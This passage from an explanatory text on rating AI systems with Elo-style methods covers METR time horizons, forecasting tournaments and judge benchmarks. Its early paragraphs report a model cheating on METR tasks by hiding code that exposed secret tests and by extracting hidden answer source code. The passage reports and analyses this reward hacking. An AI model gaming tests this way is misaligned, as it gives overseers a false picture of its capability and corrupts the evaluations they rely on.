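where b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with strengths based on the logarithms of h and t. Human working times fix the opponents' strengths, so this rating has a meaning outside the pool of AI systems.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

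| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

All three results come from the same attempts, and the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

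METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The scorer can't apply this definition, so someone has to decide whether an attempt broke the rules. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. A similar question came up when the opponent beat KataGo by leaving stray stones on the board, but those wins clearly followed the rules KataGo was using. For many computer tasks, nobody has written down all the forbidden moves, and the designers discover some only when a system makes them.

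Training a system on the scorer's results alone would reward these exploits. Penalising them requires detecting them, and if a person or a language model does that, part of the training signal again comes from a judge.

### Forecasts and markets

In a forecasting tournament, people or AI systems estimate the probability of future events, and what happens determines who was right. This is the clearest way to test claims that have no answer yet. But a forecast about 2030 can't provide a training signal until then, so developers have to use short-term questions or past events that the system hasn't learned about.

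Someone also has to word the question and decide what happened. In 2025, traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. The market still settled on "no" after a vote by holders of a digital token used to resolve disputes. The result depended on people's opinions about the word "suit", even though everyone could see what he had worn.

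Turning forecasts into matches can create another problem, even when nobody disputes the outcome. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting an honest probability.

Suppose two forecasters both know that an event has a 70% chance. If both report 70%, they tie. If one reports 71% instead, their average Brier score gets slightly worse, going from 0.2100 to 0.2101. But the 71% forecast is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so it wins 70% of the matches, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 147 points.

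The other forecaster can respond with 72%, and the two can keep raising their forecasts until both report 100%. Neither then gains by being more honest, since a lower forecast would lose 70% of the time. Each now has an average Brier score of 0.30, much worse than the 0.21 they would have received for honest forecasts. Neither benefits from stopping first, as with the two companies that improve their chatbots' tone instead of their accuracy.

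The event settles each match correctly, but winning a match is not the same as forecasting well. Deciding each match by the average score over hundreds of questions would largely remove the incentive to exaggerate. Using the Brier score as the reward would remove that incentive completely, but the designer would then have chosen a reward function.

### Judges rated by an answer key

Judges can compete for Elo ratings if an answer key determines which judge was right. In *JudgeBoard*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge whether another model had answered mathematics and science questions correctly. A judge wins a match if its verdict agrees with the answer key and its opponent's doesn't.

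Elo gives no more credit for correct verdicts on hard questions than on easy ones if every judge plays every other on all the questions and a draw counts as half a win. Bi and colleagues write that it does give more, and that this makes it better than simple accuracy. Suppose a judge has ten opponents. On an easy question that nine of them get right, a correct verdict earns one win and nine draws, or 5.5 points, and a wrong one earns a single draw, or 0.5. On a hard question that only one opponent gets right, a correct verdict earns 9.5 points and a wrong one 4.5. A correct verdict earns five points more than a wrong one in both cases, so total points put the judges in the same order as accuracy does, and so do ratings fitted to all the matches at once.

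The published ratings don't quite follow this order. On algebra, Mistral 7B was rated 978 with 52.1% accuracy, while Qwen3 8B was rated 976 with 57.4% accuracy. The gap is only two points, and an incomplete match schedule or the order of the matches could explain why the less accurate judge got the higher rating.

A breakdown by type of error is more useful than either number. Mistral 7B caught only 3.2% of the student's wrong algebra answers. It scored slightly above 50% overall because about half of the answers were right and it approved nearly everything. Even the best algebra judge, Qwen3 30B, caught only 57% of the wrong answers. In a match between two answers, a judge that accepts almost anything would have to choose on some basis other than correctness.

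An answer key is harder to build for conversations, because most have no correct answer. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one by having a language model write pairs of conversations about the same document and deliberately put one flaw, such as an invented fact or a forgotten instruction, into one conversation of each pair. A judge wins a match only if it picks the better conversation and identifies the flaw's location and type. Its opponent is the pair of conversations, so each pair also gets a rating, which measures its difficulty. The 21 judges' ratings ranged from 762 to 1959.

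No judge's opinion decides these matches, but the researchers' opinions shaped the key. They decided that "disorganized" and "evasion", two of the seven types of flaw, make a conversation worse. The model that wrote the key also had an advantage when judging. When GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, it came second as a judge and Claude Opus 4.7 came eleventh. When Opus wrote them, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times, so the key was still informative about most judges.

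The key also contained mistakes. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, mostly among those rated most difficult, so they removed the hardest 5% of pairs. This is a reasonable precaution, because a judge more careful than whoever wrote the key would lose matches on mislabelled pairs. Tang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest pairs are also the ones that best separate strong judges, but leaving them out made almost no difference to the ranking.

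These ratings can help a designer choose a judge for tasks without an answer key, as long as the tasks require the same abilities. A judge that detects invented facts in a conversation about a financial report will probably detect some of them elsewhere. Bi and colleagues say that their benchmark does not cover style, the coherence of long texts or safety. A high rating on either benchmark would be a reason to trust a judge to reject a letter of condolence that gets the dead person's name wrong, but little reason to trust it to predict which of two accurate letters a grieving reader would prefer. Researchers could ask bereaved people to choose and use their choices as a key, but that key would still consist of judged results.
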